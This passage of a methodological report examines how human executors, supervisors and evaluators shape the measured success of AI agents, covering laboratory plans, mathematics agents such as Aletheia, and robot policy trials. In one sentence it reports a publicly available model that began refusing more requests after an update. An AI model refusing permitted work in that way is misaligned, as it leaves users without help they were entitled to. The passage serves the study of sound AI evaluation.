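METR stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review, so the result does not show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The models METR tested are also more than a year old. Newer ones have been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition that uses maintainers' standards. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post from June, the best model at the time met the standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. The benchmark's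 tasks are harder than METR's, so this figure cannot be used to judge whether models have improved.

An evaluator of human-executed plans can report success at several levels of repair time. Suppose that 6 of the 14 repairs in the laboratory example took less than a minute, 5 took one to thirty minutes, and 3 took longer.

| Repair time allowed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40% |
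| Up to 1 minute | 26 | 52% |
| Up to 30 minutes | 31 | 62% |
| Any | 34 | 68% |

A hospital laboratory could choose the row that matches the time its staff can spare. But the time a repair takes is a poor measure of how much the executor contributed. Changing 73 °C to 37 °C takes a few seconds and saves the whole experiment, but only someone who knows about cell culture would think of it. In the TaskRabbit run, a one-line hint rescued the agent. The log should therefore also record what a person had to know to make each repair, for instance whether a novice could have made it using the plan and an ordinary reference book.

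### Records of human help in mathematics

Mathematicians have a similar problem when an AI system contributes to a proof and people check, correct or extend it. Some papers now describe the division of labour in words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) contains a "Declaration of human usage and AI usage" in which the author reports writing most of the text and revising tables and figures that AI tools had generated. Such a declaration is easy to write, but readers cannot learn from it how much the author had to revise.

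Other proposals sort the work into categories. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) distinguishes five levels of AI involvement, from full human control to high autonomy. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes four stages of research and separates questions such as who solved the problem and how the solution was verified, though it deliberately does not divide credit between people and AI. Separating these questions would suit agent evaluations too, because a plan can come entirely from an agent and still succeed only because a person checked it.

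The proposal closest to an intervention log is the "human-AI interaction card", which *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces for Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia. Each card is a short table that lists, in order, what people asked or did and what the AI produced, with a link to the full prompts and outputs.

One card covers a paper on constants in arithmetic geometry. People posed three related questions, and Aletheia answered each of them correctly. Another card covers a paper in which Aletheia supplied an outline and the crucial ideas for a proof, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler arguments. Readers can see at a glance that people did far more in the second case, which they couldn't tell if both papers were just labeled "AI-assisted".

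Feng and colleagues also grade each result by autonomy. Level H is primarily human work, C is a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A is essentially autonomous. Small repairs do not change the grade. Aletheia attempted 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and experts corrected minor inaccuracies in some of its solutions, but the results still count as level A. This is reasonable if the corrections were minor. But if an evaluation reports a success rate, readers would also need to know how many solutions experts corrected and whether those solutions would have passed without the corrections.

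The team used a card again for FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) consider a case where a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point and the AI then makes its argument more rigorous. They think the result might still be autonomous if the question contained no mathematical ideas and the transcript were public, but they add that only an expert would know which weak point to ask about. The user in the guessing example also only pointed to a weak step. The team avoided the problem by copying the questions unchanged and never asking Aletheia for clarification.

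People still affected the headline result through selection. The team ran Aletheia with two different underlying models and chose a preferred solution for each problem, partly using its own expertise. By majority expert opinion, one version solved four problems and the other five, but choosing between their solutions raised the total to six. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this choice in the text, but their card has no row for it. An evaluator who adopts the format should add one and list how many attempts people chose from.

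OpenAI also submitted solutions to FirstProof, and experts regard five of them as correct. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports that OpenAI has said people guided its model but has not disclosed how. Without a record of that guidance, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's five solutions are a better or worse result than Aletheia's six.

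## Separating the plan's quality from the executor's skill

An intervention log shows what each executor did to each plan, but a fair comparison of agents also depends on who received which plans. In the simple model of the executor, one agent's plans are sound 40% of the time and the other's 80%. If experts carry out the weaker agent's plans and novices carry out the stronger agent's, the weaker agent succeeds in 67% of runs and the stronger one in 24%, and more runs with the same assignment would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

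Different agents' plans can go to executors of different skill without anyone intending it. For example, a laboratory manager may give the protocols that look difficult to the most experienced technician, and most of those protocols may come from one agent.

### Random assignment and crossed designs

Assigning plans at random prevents systematic differences in executor skill between agents, but large differences can still arise by chance in a small study. If an evaluator has four experts and four novices and randomly assigns four people to each of two agents, there is a 49% chance that one agent gets at least three of the experts. Randomizing the experts and novices separately ensures that each agent gets two of each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI beforehand, and balancing the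 groups on both.

Expertise in the field is not enough to establish an executor's skill, because people who work well alone do not necessarily work well with an AI system. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.34 between the two abilities, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.54. At 0.34, differences in solo ability would account for about 12% of the differences in ability with AI (0.34²). The correlation may be higher for carrying out a fixed plan, which is a narrower job than working with an AI system. Having executors carry out a few practice plans from a third source would measure the relevant skill more directly than a written test.

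In a crossed design, executors at every skill level carry out plans from every agent. With the success rates from the simple model, the results would look like this:

| | Agent with 40% sound plans | Agent with 80% sound plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67% | 86% | 19 points |
| Novices | 13% | 24% | 11 points |

Each row compares the agents using people of similar skill, and both rows rank the agents correctly. Showing that the gap between agents is wider for experts than for novices takes far more runs. Each row contains half of the runs, so its difference has twice the variance of the overall difference, and subtracting one row's difference from the other's doubles the variance again. An interaction (a difference between differences) therefore needs about four times as many runs as an overall difference of the same size. Here the interaction is also about half as large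 as the average difference, 8 points against 15, which roughly quadruples the number again, to about sixteen times.

Existing studies are rarely that big. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 researchers discussed 16 studies of how AI affects human performance. The median study had 110 participants. If 110 people are split evenly among the four cells of such a table and each produces one success or failure, the margin of error for the interaction can be plus or minus 37 percentage points.

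If the same person carries out both agents' plans for a task, what they learn from the first plan usually affects the result of the second. In Planorama, the interface in which people answered questions by following AI-written plans, a user who had finished one plan would already have known the answer. A technician who has just grown cells at 37 °C would know to use that temperature again if the second protocol omitted it. Reversing the order for half of the technicians doesn't fully solve the problem, because a good plan probably teaches them more than a bad one.

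The usual solution is to give each person plans from both agents, but for different tasks. In the following schedule, A and B are the agents.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Expert 2 | B | A | B | A |
| Novice 1 | A | A | B | B |
| Novice 2 | B | B | A | A |

Each participant carries out two plans from each agent, and one expert and one novice carry out each plan. The order of the tasks should also vary, since people may improve with practice. Planorama's users became more accurate on average as they saw more questions. However, the more skilled users also answered more questions, which could explain part of this pattern.

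Crossing does not help if the executors are used to one agent's plans. Surgical trials have the same problem, known as differential expertise bias. *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part I* describes a trial in which a surgeon with more experience in procedure A treats 70% of the patients in both groups and a surgeon with more experience in procedure B treats the other 30%, which favours procedure A. A technician who has worked with one agent for a year and knows its abbreviations could bias a comparison in the same way.

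Some surgical trials keep surgeons' unequal familiarity with two operations from biasing the comparison by using two sets of surgeons, each performing only the operation they know well. *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* describes this design, in which patients are still randomly assigned to an operation. Applied to agents, the design would show how each one performs with people accustomed to it, which may be what a buyer wants to know. But the two sets of people could also differ in general skill, so the evaluator would need many executors for each agent. Recruiting people who have used neither agent is simpler.

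### The item response model

Even with random assignment, one plan may by chance get better executors than another, especially when only a few people carry out each plan. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this in Planorama with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a test-taker's skill from the difficulty of the questions. They treated each pair of a question and a plan as a test item.

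Let t be the executor's skill and b the difficulty of the item. Both can be any number, while a chance of success p has to stay between 0 and 1. The model therefore works with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), and assumes that their logarithm rises in a straight line with the gap between skill and difficulty:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = g(t − b)

Solving for p gives

p = sigmoid(g(t − b)) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(t − b)))

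When an executor's skill equals an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, g, sets how quickly that chance changes as skill passes the difficulty, so items with a larger g separate skilled executors from unskilled ones more sharply.

For example, two plans for the same question might both have g = 1, with b = −0.5 for plan A, the better plan, and b = 0.5 for plan B.

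| Executor | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (t = −0.5) | 50% | 27% |
| Middling (t = 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| Strong (t = 1.5) | 88% | 73% |

Plan A is better than plan B, but if the weak user gets plan A and the strong user gets plan B, plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 73%. When the middling user carries out both, plan A succeeds 73% of the time and plan B 50%. Compared with plan B, plan A multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 for every user in the table. Because both plans address the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

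No user carries out both plans for a question, so the model estimates each user's skill from their other questions. It estimates all the skills and difficulties together by finding values that make the observed successes and failures likely. This works only if the assignments overlap. Suppose strong users received only B plans and weak users only A plans. Adding 1 to every strong user's skill and 1 to every B plan's difficulty would leave each t − b unchanged, and the model would fit the data equally well. No amount of such data could show whether the users or the plans were responsible for the results.

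Balepur and colleagues also used the time users took, but only when the answer was correct, because a long failure could mean either confusion or persistence. They fitted the model to the first 80% of each user's history and tested it on the rest. It predicted accuracy in the remaining runs almost as well as in the runs it was fitted to, though it was much worse at predicting time. Removing the users' skill from the model made it fit noticeably worse. Simple averages still led to the same broad conclusion, that people's preferences are a poor guide to which plans help them. The two methods should agree after random assignment, because the model then mainly reduces noise instead of correcting a biased comparison.

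### Where the model can mislead

Comparing two plans by b alone is safe only if their values of g are similar. Two plans can both have b = 0 and suit different people:

| | Weak executor (t = −1) | Strong executor (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C (g = 0.5) | 38% | 62% |
| Plan D (g = 2) | 12% | 88% |

A hospital with experienced staff should choose plan D, while a novice would do better with plan C. In Planorama, the maths plans with the highest g tended to be longer than those with the lowest, and the trivia plans with the highest g contained unusual or complicated steps, such as searching for a timeline. An evaluator should therefore use the model to calculate each plan's success rate for the kind of executor who will use it, instead of ranking plans by difficulty.

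A flaw that every executor repairs does not raise the plan's estimated difficulty, b. If an agent writes 73 °C and every technician sets the incubator to 37 °C, the runs succeed and b stays low, even though a robot following the plan as written would kill the cells. The evaluator can reduce this problem by fitting the model to unaided success instead of as-run success, but this requires a complete log of interventions.

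The model also represents each executor's skill with a single value, t, although repairing a plan and carrying it out well are different abilities. A senior scientist who rarely does bench work may spot every wrong temperature and still contaminate the dishes. That person would do comparatively well with flawed but easy plans and badly with sound but delicate ones, a pattern that one value cannot capture.

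Difficulty is also relative to the people tested. Balepur and colleagues' model assumes that skills are centred on zero, so a typical participant succeeds about half the time on an item with b = 0. A plan with b = 0 in a study of professional technicians would be much harder than one with b = 0 in a study of first-year students. To compare two studies, an evaluator needs a link between them, such as a few reference plans that both groups carry out.

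### Many runs by a few people

Evaluators often have few executors and ask each to do many runs. These runs are not independent, because a careless person is likely to be careless in all of them. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike one person's results are, as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people.

If single results have variance v, the sum of n results from one person has variance nv plus n(n − 1) shared terms of rv each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of that person's average:

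(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the dependence inflates the variance. With 10 executors, 20 runs each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 runs therefore estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 69 runs (200/2.9), each by a different person. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to about 12.

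Modest differences in skill can produce a correlation of 0.1. In the item response model with g = 1, it roughly corresponds to a group in which, if the average executor succeeds with a plan 50% of the time, an executor one standard deviation above average succeeds with it 65% of the time.

Real trials have to allow for correlations of this size. *Improving hand hygiene of young children with a digital intervention* assigned whole day-care centres to one condition or the other, assuming 30 children per centre. A within-centre correlation of 0.102 gave a design effect of 3.958, which raised the required sample from 31 children to 123.

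Recruiting more executors helps more than adding runs per executor. Forty executors with 5 runs each also produce 200 runs, but these are worth about 143 independent ones. With only 10 executors, even an unlimited number of runs would be worth at most 100 independent ones, because the extra runs tell the evaluator more about those 10 people but nothing more about anyone else. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* notes that if results within a group are perfectly correlated, the effective sample size is the number of groups.

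The calculation changes when two agents are being compared. If 5 executors work only with agent A and 5 only with agent B, the design effect of 2.9 still applies. But if each of the 10 carries out ten plans from each agent, a careless executor lowers both agents' scores, and the effect largely cancels out in the comparison. The variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − r, so the 200 runs give about as much precision as 222 independent ones. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) derives a general formula for medical trials in several centres and similarly finds that grouping can either reduce or increase statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

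To benefit from crossing, the evaluator has to include the executor in the statistical analysis. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* reports that leaving out treatment centres, the equivalent of executors, reduces power by 4.3% at a correlation of 0.10 and by 12.1% at 0.25, in a trial designed for 80% power. The benefit also depends on no executor doing unusually well with one agent's plans, since such differences do not cancel out.

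Results are also grouped by plan. If 200 people carry out the same 10 plans, the evaluator learns a lot about those plans but much less about the agent that wrote them. The correlation within a plan is probably far higher than 0.1, because a fatal flaw tends to make every attempt fail unless somebody repairs it.

### When people do not follow the plan

Random assignment determines which plan people receive, but they still decide what to do with it. Some will ignore it, just as participants in biology trials can decide how much to use the AI they are given.

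In a hypothetical trial, 100 people receive an agent's protocol and 100 similar people receive a laboratory's standard one. In the first group 42 succeed, and in the second 30. The effect of being given the agent's protocol, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is 12 percentage points. It compares people by the protocol they were given, so it stays valid however many of them ignore that protocol.

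Now suppose that only 60 of the first 100 followed the agent's plan, and that 33 of them (55%) succeeded. The other 40 fell back on the standard protocol, and 9 of them (22.5%) succeeded. It is tempting to compare 55% with the second group's 30% and conclude that following the plan adds 25 points. But the people who ignored the plan were evidently weaker, and the second group contains such people as well. Because chance formed the groups, about 40 people in the second group would also have ignored the agent's plan. They too would succeed about 9 times with the standard protocol, which leaves 21 successes among the other 60, or 35%. For the people who would follow it, the plan raised the success rate from 35% to 55%, or by 20 points. There is a shortcut:

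effect of following the plan = effect of being given it ÷ share who followed it = 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20 points

If 10% of the second group had obtained and followed the agent's plan anyway, the divisor would be 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the effect would be 24 points.

This estimate, the complier average causal effect, needs more than random assignment. Above all, receiving the plan must make no difference to people who do not follow it. This assumption fails if someone sets the plan aside but still uses the temperature it specifies, or loses an hour reading it. One person's assignment must also not affect another's result, as it could if participants swap tips. There must be no one who would follow the agent's plan only if they were not given it, though such people are probably rare. The estimate describes only the people who follow the plan because they receive it, so the 40 who ignored it might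 have gained more or less from following it.

Following a plan is also a matter of degree. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as compliant if they use the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of their tasks. A technician who carries out 70% of a plan's steps would fail a similar test but could still benefit from the plan. If a looser definition counted 75 people as compliant instead of 60, the same trial's estimated effect on compliers would be 16 points instead of 20. The guidelines sensibly treat the effect of assignment as the main result and use the effect on compliers as a check.

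Excluding people who abandon a plan is worse than either method. Balepur and colleagues excluded runs in which users wrote their own plan or switched to the other one. This keeps a user's own plan from counting towards the AI's score, but users decide whether to abandon a plan after seeing it. If the people who would have failed with a confusing plan abandon it, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. An evaluator can keep these runs under the originally assigned plan and report how often people abandoned each plan.

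Finding out who followed the plan requires logs or honest answers. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This would also suit human executors, who may otherwise hide corrections they were not supposed to make.

### Fidelity and Type III error

Evaluators of social programmes have long had to ask whether participants received the programme. *Assessing Treatment Implementation Amid the Slings and Arrows of Reality* (Rezmovic, 1984) describes an experiment with four programmes for ex-offenders in Chicago between 1977 and 1979. Two used volunteer counsellors, one employed ex-offenders as helpers, and one offered only employment counselling and referrals. The evaluators found no significant differences between the programmes. They later discovered that volunteers had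 no set schedule for meeting their clients, and that only 5% of the experimental group had worked with a counsellor for at least five hours a month. The evaluators had not been allowed to observe or record the sessions.

Concluding from such a result that counselling does not work would be a Type III error, which means judging a programme that was never delivered as designed. The name follows Type I error (a false alarm) and Type II error (a missed effect) in statistics, though Mitroff and Bonoma use "error of the third kind" to mean conducting the wrong experiment. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) illustrates Type III error with a study by Dobson and Cook, apparently of the same programme, in which one in twenty clients received what the report described.

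Evaluators can separate a plan's quality from the executor's skill by measuring treatment fidelity, the degree to which people deliver a programme as its designers intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) assesses fidelity by comparing the content, frequency, duration and coverage of what people delivered with the design. All four apply to a laboratory plan. If an agent tells a technician to feed every dish with a certain medium every two days for two weeks, the evaluator can check which medium the technician used, how often, for how long and in how many dishes.

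Some deviations from a plan matter more than others. Carroll and colleagues note that a programme may still work if people deliver only its essential components, but that if nobody knows which those are, people need to follow the whole programme. An evaluator could ask specialists to mark a plan's essential steps before the first run. Otherwise, scoring by the percentage of steps followed would count a missing label the same as a missing dose of medium.

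Low fidelity can come from the plan as well as the executor. Carroll and colleagues cite a study of guidelines for family doctors, who by their own account were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. An agent that writes vaguely may therefore cause its own plans to go wrong, unless a command grammar forces it to be specific.

The plan can also change before it reaches the executor. MDRC, an American organisation that evaluates social programmes, distinguishes the treatment planned, the treatment offered and the treatment received. In an agent evaluation, these are the steps the agent wrote, the version the evaluator handed over and the steps the executor carried out. An evaluator who tidies up a protocol before printing it changes the treatment offered, so the log has to start from the agent's own wording.

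The agent itself may change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had started refusing more requests after an update, though its name hadn't changed. If early and later participants used different versions, the study no longer tests a single agent. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the version, if the developer allows it.

Evaluators have often neglected fidelity. *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* (1998) examined 162 studies of prevention programmes published between 1980 and 1994. Only 39 specified procedures for documenting fidelity, and only 13 of those considered it when analysing the programme's effects.

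With human executors, a Type III error (judging a plan that was not carried out as written) can also make the plan look better than it is. Counselling usually looks ineffective when nobody delivers it, but a bad protocol can look excellent if technicians rewrite it without saying so. Comparing runs that followed the plan with runs that didn't will not reliably show whether the changes helped or hurt, because careful people may both follow instructions more closely and handle cells better. The evaluator can instead give executors the same plans and randomly assign how much latitude each has to change them. The difference in success between the low-latitude and high-latitude groups then shows how much that freedom helped or harmed.

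## Robot trials: who sets the scene, steps in and scores

When a robot does the physical work, no technician can misread a step or quietly correct it. But people still do much of the work around each trial, and they can affect the result without changing the plan.

The agent in a robot trial is usually a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. For example, a policy might have to make a robot arm put a mug on a coaster.

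| What a person does | How it can raise the score | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges the objects | Turns the mug's handle towards the gripper | Puts the mug in shadow |
| Describes the scene to the robot | Lists the objects, so the system needn't recognize them | Forgets to mention the coaster |
| Stops the robot | Keeps a slow run going until it succeeds | Presses the emergency stop just before the arm corrects itself |
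| Rescues the robot | Pushes the mug back within reach | Moves the mug as the gripper closes |
| Judges success | Accepts a mug that is half off the coaster | Rejects a mug that is slightly off centre |
| Resets the scene | Returns the mug to a spot where the robot has succeeded before | Leaves the mug somewhere harder to reach |

The arrangement of the objects can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, compared two policies for folding a T-shirt, with 25 runs per policy spread across five starting layouts. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the layouts, so the weaker policy succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs from the other two. An evaluator could have reported anything from 30% to 100% for that policy by choosing which layouts to use.

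The weaker policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of these layouts. After somebody reorganized the lab, the researchers ran it eight more times from the same four layouts, and it failed every time. Because the layouts were the same, the researchers could infer that something else in the surroundings had probably changed.

Observers can also disagree about whether a robot succeeded. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

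### Separate scores for the plan and the robot

Robots make execution errors too, such as dropping a can. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such errors in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They tested SayCan, a Google system in which a language model planned and a one-armed mobile robot acted in an office kitchen. The robot had a set of trained skills, such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, the language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a second model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest result.

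The researchers tested 101 instructions, such as "Bring me a fruit". For plan success, three people judged whether the chosen skills could fulfil the instruction, regardless of what the robot then did. For execution success, three people watched the robot and judged whether it had carried out the instruction. A majority decided each case.

| Setting | Plan success | Execution success | Execution ÷ plan |
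|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills | 84% | 74% | 0.88 |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Mock kitchen, with a weaker language model | 70% | 61% | 0.87 |

The last column is the chance that the robot correctly carried out a valid plan (f in the simple model of the executor), assuming no invalid plan succeeded by luck. Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the planning, but the robot carried out the plans much less reliably. Someone who saw only the drop from 74% to 60% might have blamed the language model.

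The two language models differed by 14 points in planning and 13 in execution. The simple model predicts an execution gap of about 12 points for an executor that makes no repairs and has an f of 0.88. In a separate test of 21 requests involving drawers, every plan was valid, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks.

SayCan's language model received no report of whether a step had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added such reports as text. In its kitchen trials, a trained image classifier reported whether each skill had succeeded, while people told the language model which objects were present. The researchers deliberately disrupted some runs. Across 120 evaluations, SayCan alone succeeded 30.8% of the time, SayCan with success reports 48.7%, and SayCan with both success and object reports 60.4%.

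The last 12 points show how much the planner gained from nearly perfect object recognition, which the robot did not have. The paper describes its use of human observers as a limiting assumption. In tabletop trials, where software recognized the objects and judged success, the success rate still rose from 20% to 90%, with ten runs per task. The planner could therefore use imperfect descriptions too, at least in a simpler setting.

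In one of the paper's demonstrations, the robot failed to lift a purple block. The system then received a hint, "the purple block is too heavy", and proposed finding a lighter one. A robot working alone would have needed a way to find out why the lift failed.

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. If such a model doesn't write out a plan, nobody can score its planning separately. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language-action models with agents that control robots using general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose agents made more progress in 394 and the vision-language-action models in 265, with 242 ties. None of the eight systems completed more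 than 13% of the tasks in any category.

### Limiting the evaluator's influence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs a task write detailed success criteria in advance and that someone else score the trials. Evaluators should alternate between policies within one session, without knowing which policy is running. The people who trained the robot should not be evaluators, because they know how to arrange a scene so that it succeeds.

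Toyota Research Institute, where several of these researchers work, applied much of this advice on a large scale. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), its team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition. The evaluator saw the desired layout overlaid on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Every policy then ran once from that layout, in random order, before the evaluator set up the next layout.

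Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27% of the runs and disagreed about success in only 2.31% of them, so careless scoring cannot have changed the results much. Evaluators also decided when to end each run, which did affect the results. In one task, turning a mug the right way up, policies did better on the real robot than in a simulation that stopped after a fixed time. When the team stopped the real runs after the same amount of time, the success rate was similarly low.

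When researchers cannot set up some trials fairly, excluding them before scoring prevents the results from influencing which ones are dropped. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 blind trials in 28 blocks, each with one layout and one instruction. The researchers dropped another five blocks before scoring because they could not reproduce the layouts reliably. Operator fatigue is another problem in long sessions. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a procedure in which software shuffles the trials and hides the policies' names, and the operator takes breaks between groups of trials.

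Many laboratories can share the work of evaluating robot policies without favouring their own if evaluators do not know which policy they are running. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions compared seven policies in pairs. An evaluator received two anonymous policies, chose a task, arranged a scene and ran both from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. Evaluators often preferred one policy even when the scores were equal, for example because it had moved more confidently.

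For each task, evaluators also ran the other five policies to produce a complete reference ranking. The paired comparisons matched this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, but they had an advantage because the reference used the same tasks and evaluators. Letting evaluators choose the tasks is also better suited to ranking policies than to measuring success rates, since an evaluator who prefers easy tasks raises every policy's success rate.

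RoboColosseum extends this approach to 124 sites and employs full-time operators, who also rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The ranking combines these ratings with the results in an item response model that treats every task as equally good at separating stronger systems from weaker ones. To test the rankings, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves. The halves ranked about 85% of system pairs the same way for two of the robots, but only 59% for a third, where chance would give 50%. For that robot, the ranking depended heavily on which sites took part.

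In another part of the study, each policy was meant to get 25 trials on each of several fixed tasks. Operators stopped one policy for safety reasons after a single trial with a drawer, and another after nine trials with a microwave. The researchers scored the missing 24 drawer trials and 16 microwave trials as failures. Without the drawer task, the first policy's average success rate on that robot would have been 38% instead of 30%. Counting dangerous behaviour as failure is reasonable, but the drawer score of zero does not measure how often the policy would have opened the drawer. Nguyen and colleagues mark both cases in their results, so readers can recalculate the averages.

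Recordings let people who were not in the room score the trials. In *RoboDojo* (2026), three evaluators independently score each video without knowing which policy it shows, and the final score is the average of the three scores. The organizers publish the videos and accept appeals.

Software can also take over most of the evaluator's work. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) trained one model to recognize success from camera images and another to put the objects back after each run. Their system completed about 850 runs in 24 hours and needed human help three times. They estimate that a person would have needed about 16 hours for the same number of runs. In a separate comparison with 50 runs per policy and task, the automatic results had a correlation of 0.942 with those of human evaluators.

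Automation also introduces errors. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 runs of one policy and found that the system had wrongly counted three as successes. The system also repeats any run in which a motor fails and leaves the failed run out of the results. This is fair if the motor was faulty, but many of the failures happened because the policy had driven the arm hard into its surroundings. A policy that often does this gets extra attempts, so its reported success rate may be higher than it would be in unattended use.

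*ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids resets, so no one has to tidy up the objects. Five policies play with sets of five to seven objects, which acrylic barriers keep within the robot's reach. Each policy starts from the same arrangement and has the same amount of time, but a policy that makes a mess may then face harder tasks than one that doesn't.

| Protocol | Physical trials | Human influence it removes or limits | Human influence that remains |
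|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Research Institute | 1,800 | Favouring a policy, uneven layouts, unchecked scoring | Ending runs |
| RoboArena | 612 paired comparisons, 4,284 runs in all | Favouring a policy, one laboratory's habits | Choosing tasks, resetting, scoring |
| RoboColosseum | 5,699 paired comparisons, plus up to 25 runs per policy on each of 20 fixed tasks | Favouring a policy in the paired comparisons | Choosing and rating tasks, resetting, safety stops, scoring |
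| RoboDojo | 10 per policy and task | Uneven layouts, reliance on a single scorer | Judging partial progress from video |
| AutoEval | 50 per policy and task in the comparison with people | Resetting and scoring each run | Training the software, occasional rescues |

Blinding does not stop an evaluator from treating two anonymous policies differently. An evaluator who has just watched policy A knock over a mug may put the mug in a safer place for policy B. Matching the layout to a photograph reduces this risk, and randomizing the order of the policies prevents the bias from always helping the same one.

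### Counting interventions

Robots that work for hours usually have a supervisor who steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers often report how much they needed this person. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of a run during which an intervention is active, averaged over all runs. Another common measure is

mean time between interventions = operating time ÷ number of interventions

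A robot's intervention rate depends on what counts as an intervention and as operating time. *AutoInspect* (2024) reports 25 interventions for a robot inspecting an industrial site. Of these, 12 were minor, 9 were serious and 4 were "fatal", meaning that somebody had to restart the software or reboot a computer. The paper gives a figure of 78 hours between interventions, which excludes the minor ones. Including them would reduce it to about 41 hours (78 × 13/25). But the robot spent only 13 hours on active missions, so there was roughly one serious or fatal intervention per mission hour.

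Averages also don't show when the interventions happen. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robots moved autonomously for over 90% of the mission time but only about 80% of the distance. The safety operator tended to intervene briefly but often, and only in some parts of a mission. A buyer whose forest is mostly as difficult as those parts should expect to intervene far more often than the average.

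The supervisor's caution affects all of these figures. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks in ten hours. It completes 70 without difficulty and gets stuck in 30. Left alone, it would free itself and finish 18 of those 30, so its success rate without help is 88%.

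| Supervisor | What happens in the 30 difficult runs | Interventions logged | Mean time between interventions | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Waits two minutes, then ends the 12 runs that are still stuck | 12 | 50 minutes | 88% |
| Nervous | Ends all 30 at once, and each counts as a failure | 30 | 20 minutes | 70% |
| Rescuing | Frees the robot all 30 times, and it finishes | 30 | 20 minutes | 100% |
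| Rescuing without logging | Does the same but records nothing | 0 | No interventions to measure | 100% |

The nervous supervisor makes the robot look worse than it is, and the rescuing supervisor hides its failures, so the success rate and the number of interventions are informative only together. With a complete log, an evaluator can calculate bounds as for any repaired plan, here 70% and 100%. To find the true figure, 88%, the supervisor would have to wait and see whether the robot succeeds without help.

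A fixed rule about when to step in removes much of the operator's discretion. In *Habilis-β* (2026), a robot repeats a task, typically for an hour. If one cycle exceeds its time limit, the researchers record an intervention and reset the robot. On the real robot, operators can also stop a run at any time, which counts as an intervention. Reporting time-outs and operator stops separately would show how much of the total depends on how cautious the operator is.

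Some robots ask for help when they are uncertain. Their threshold for asking then affects how often a person steps in, just as a supervisor's caution does, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* advises researchers to report how they detect uncertainty and how they calibrate the detector.

### Remote operation

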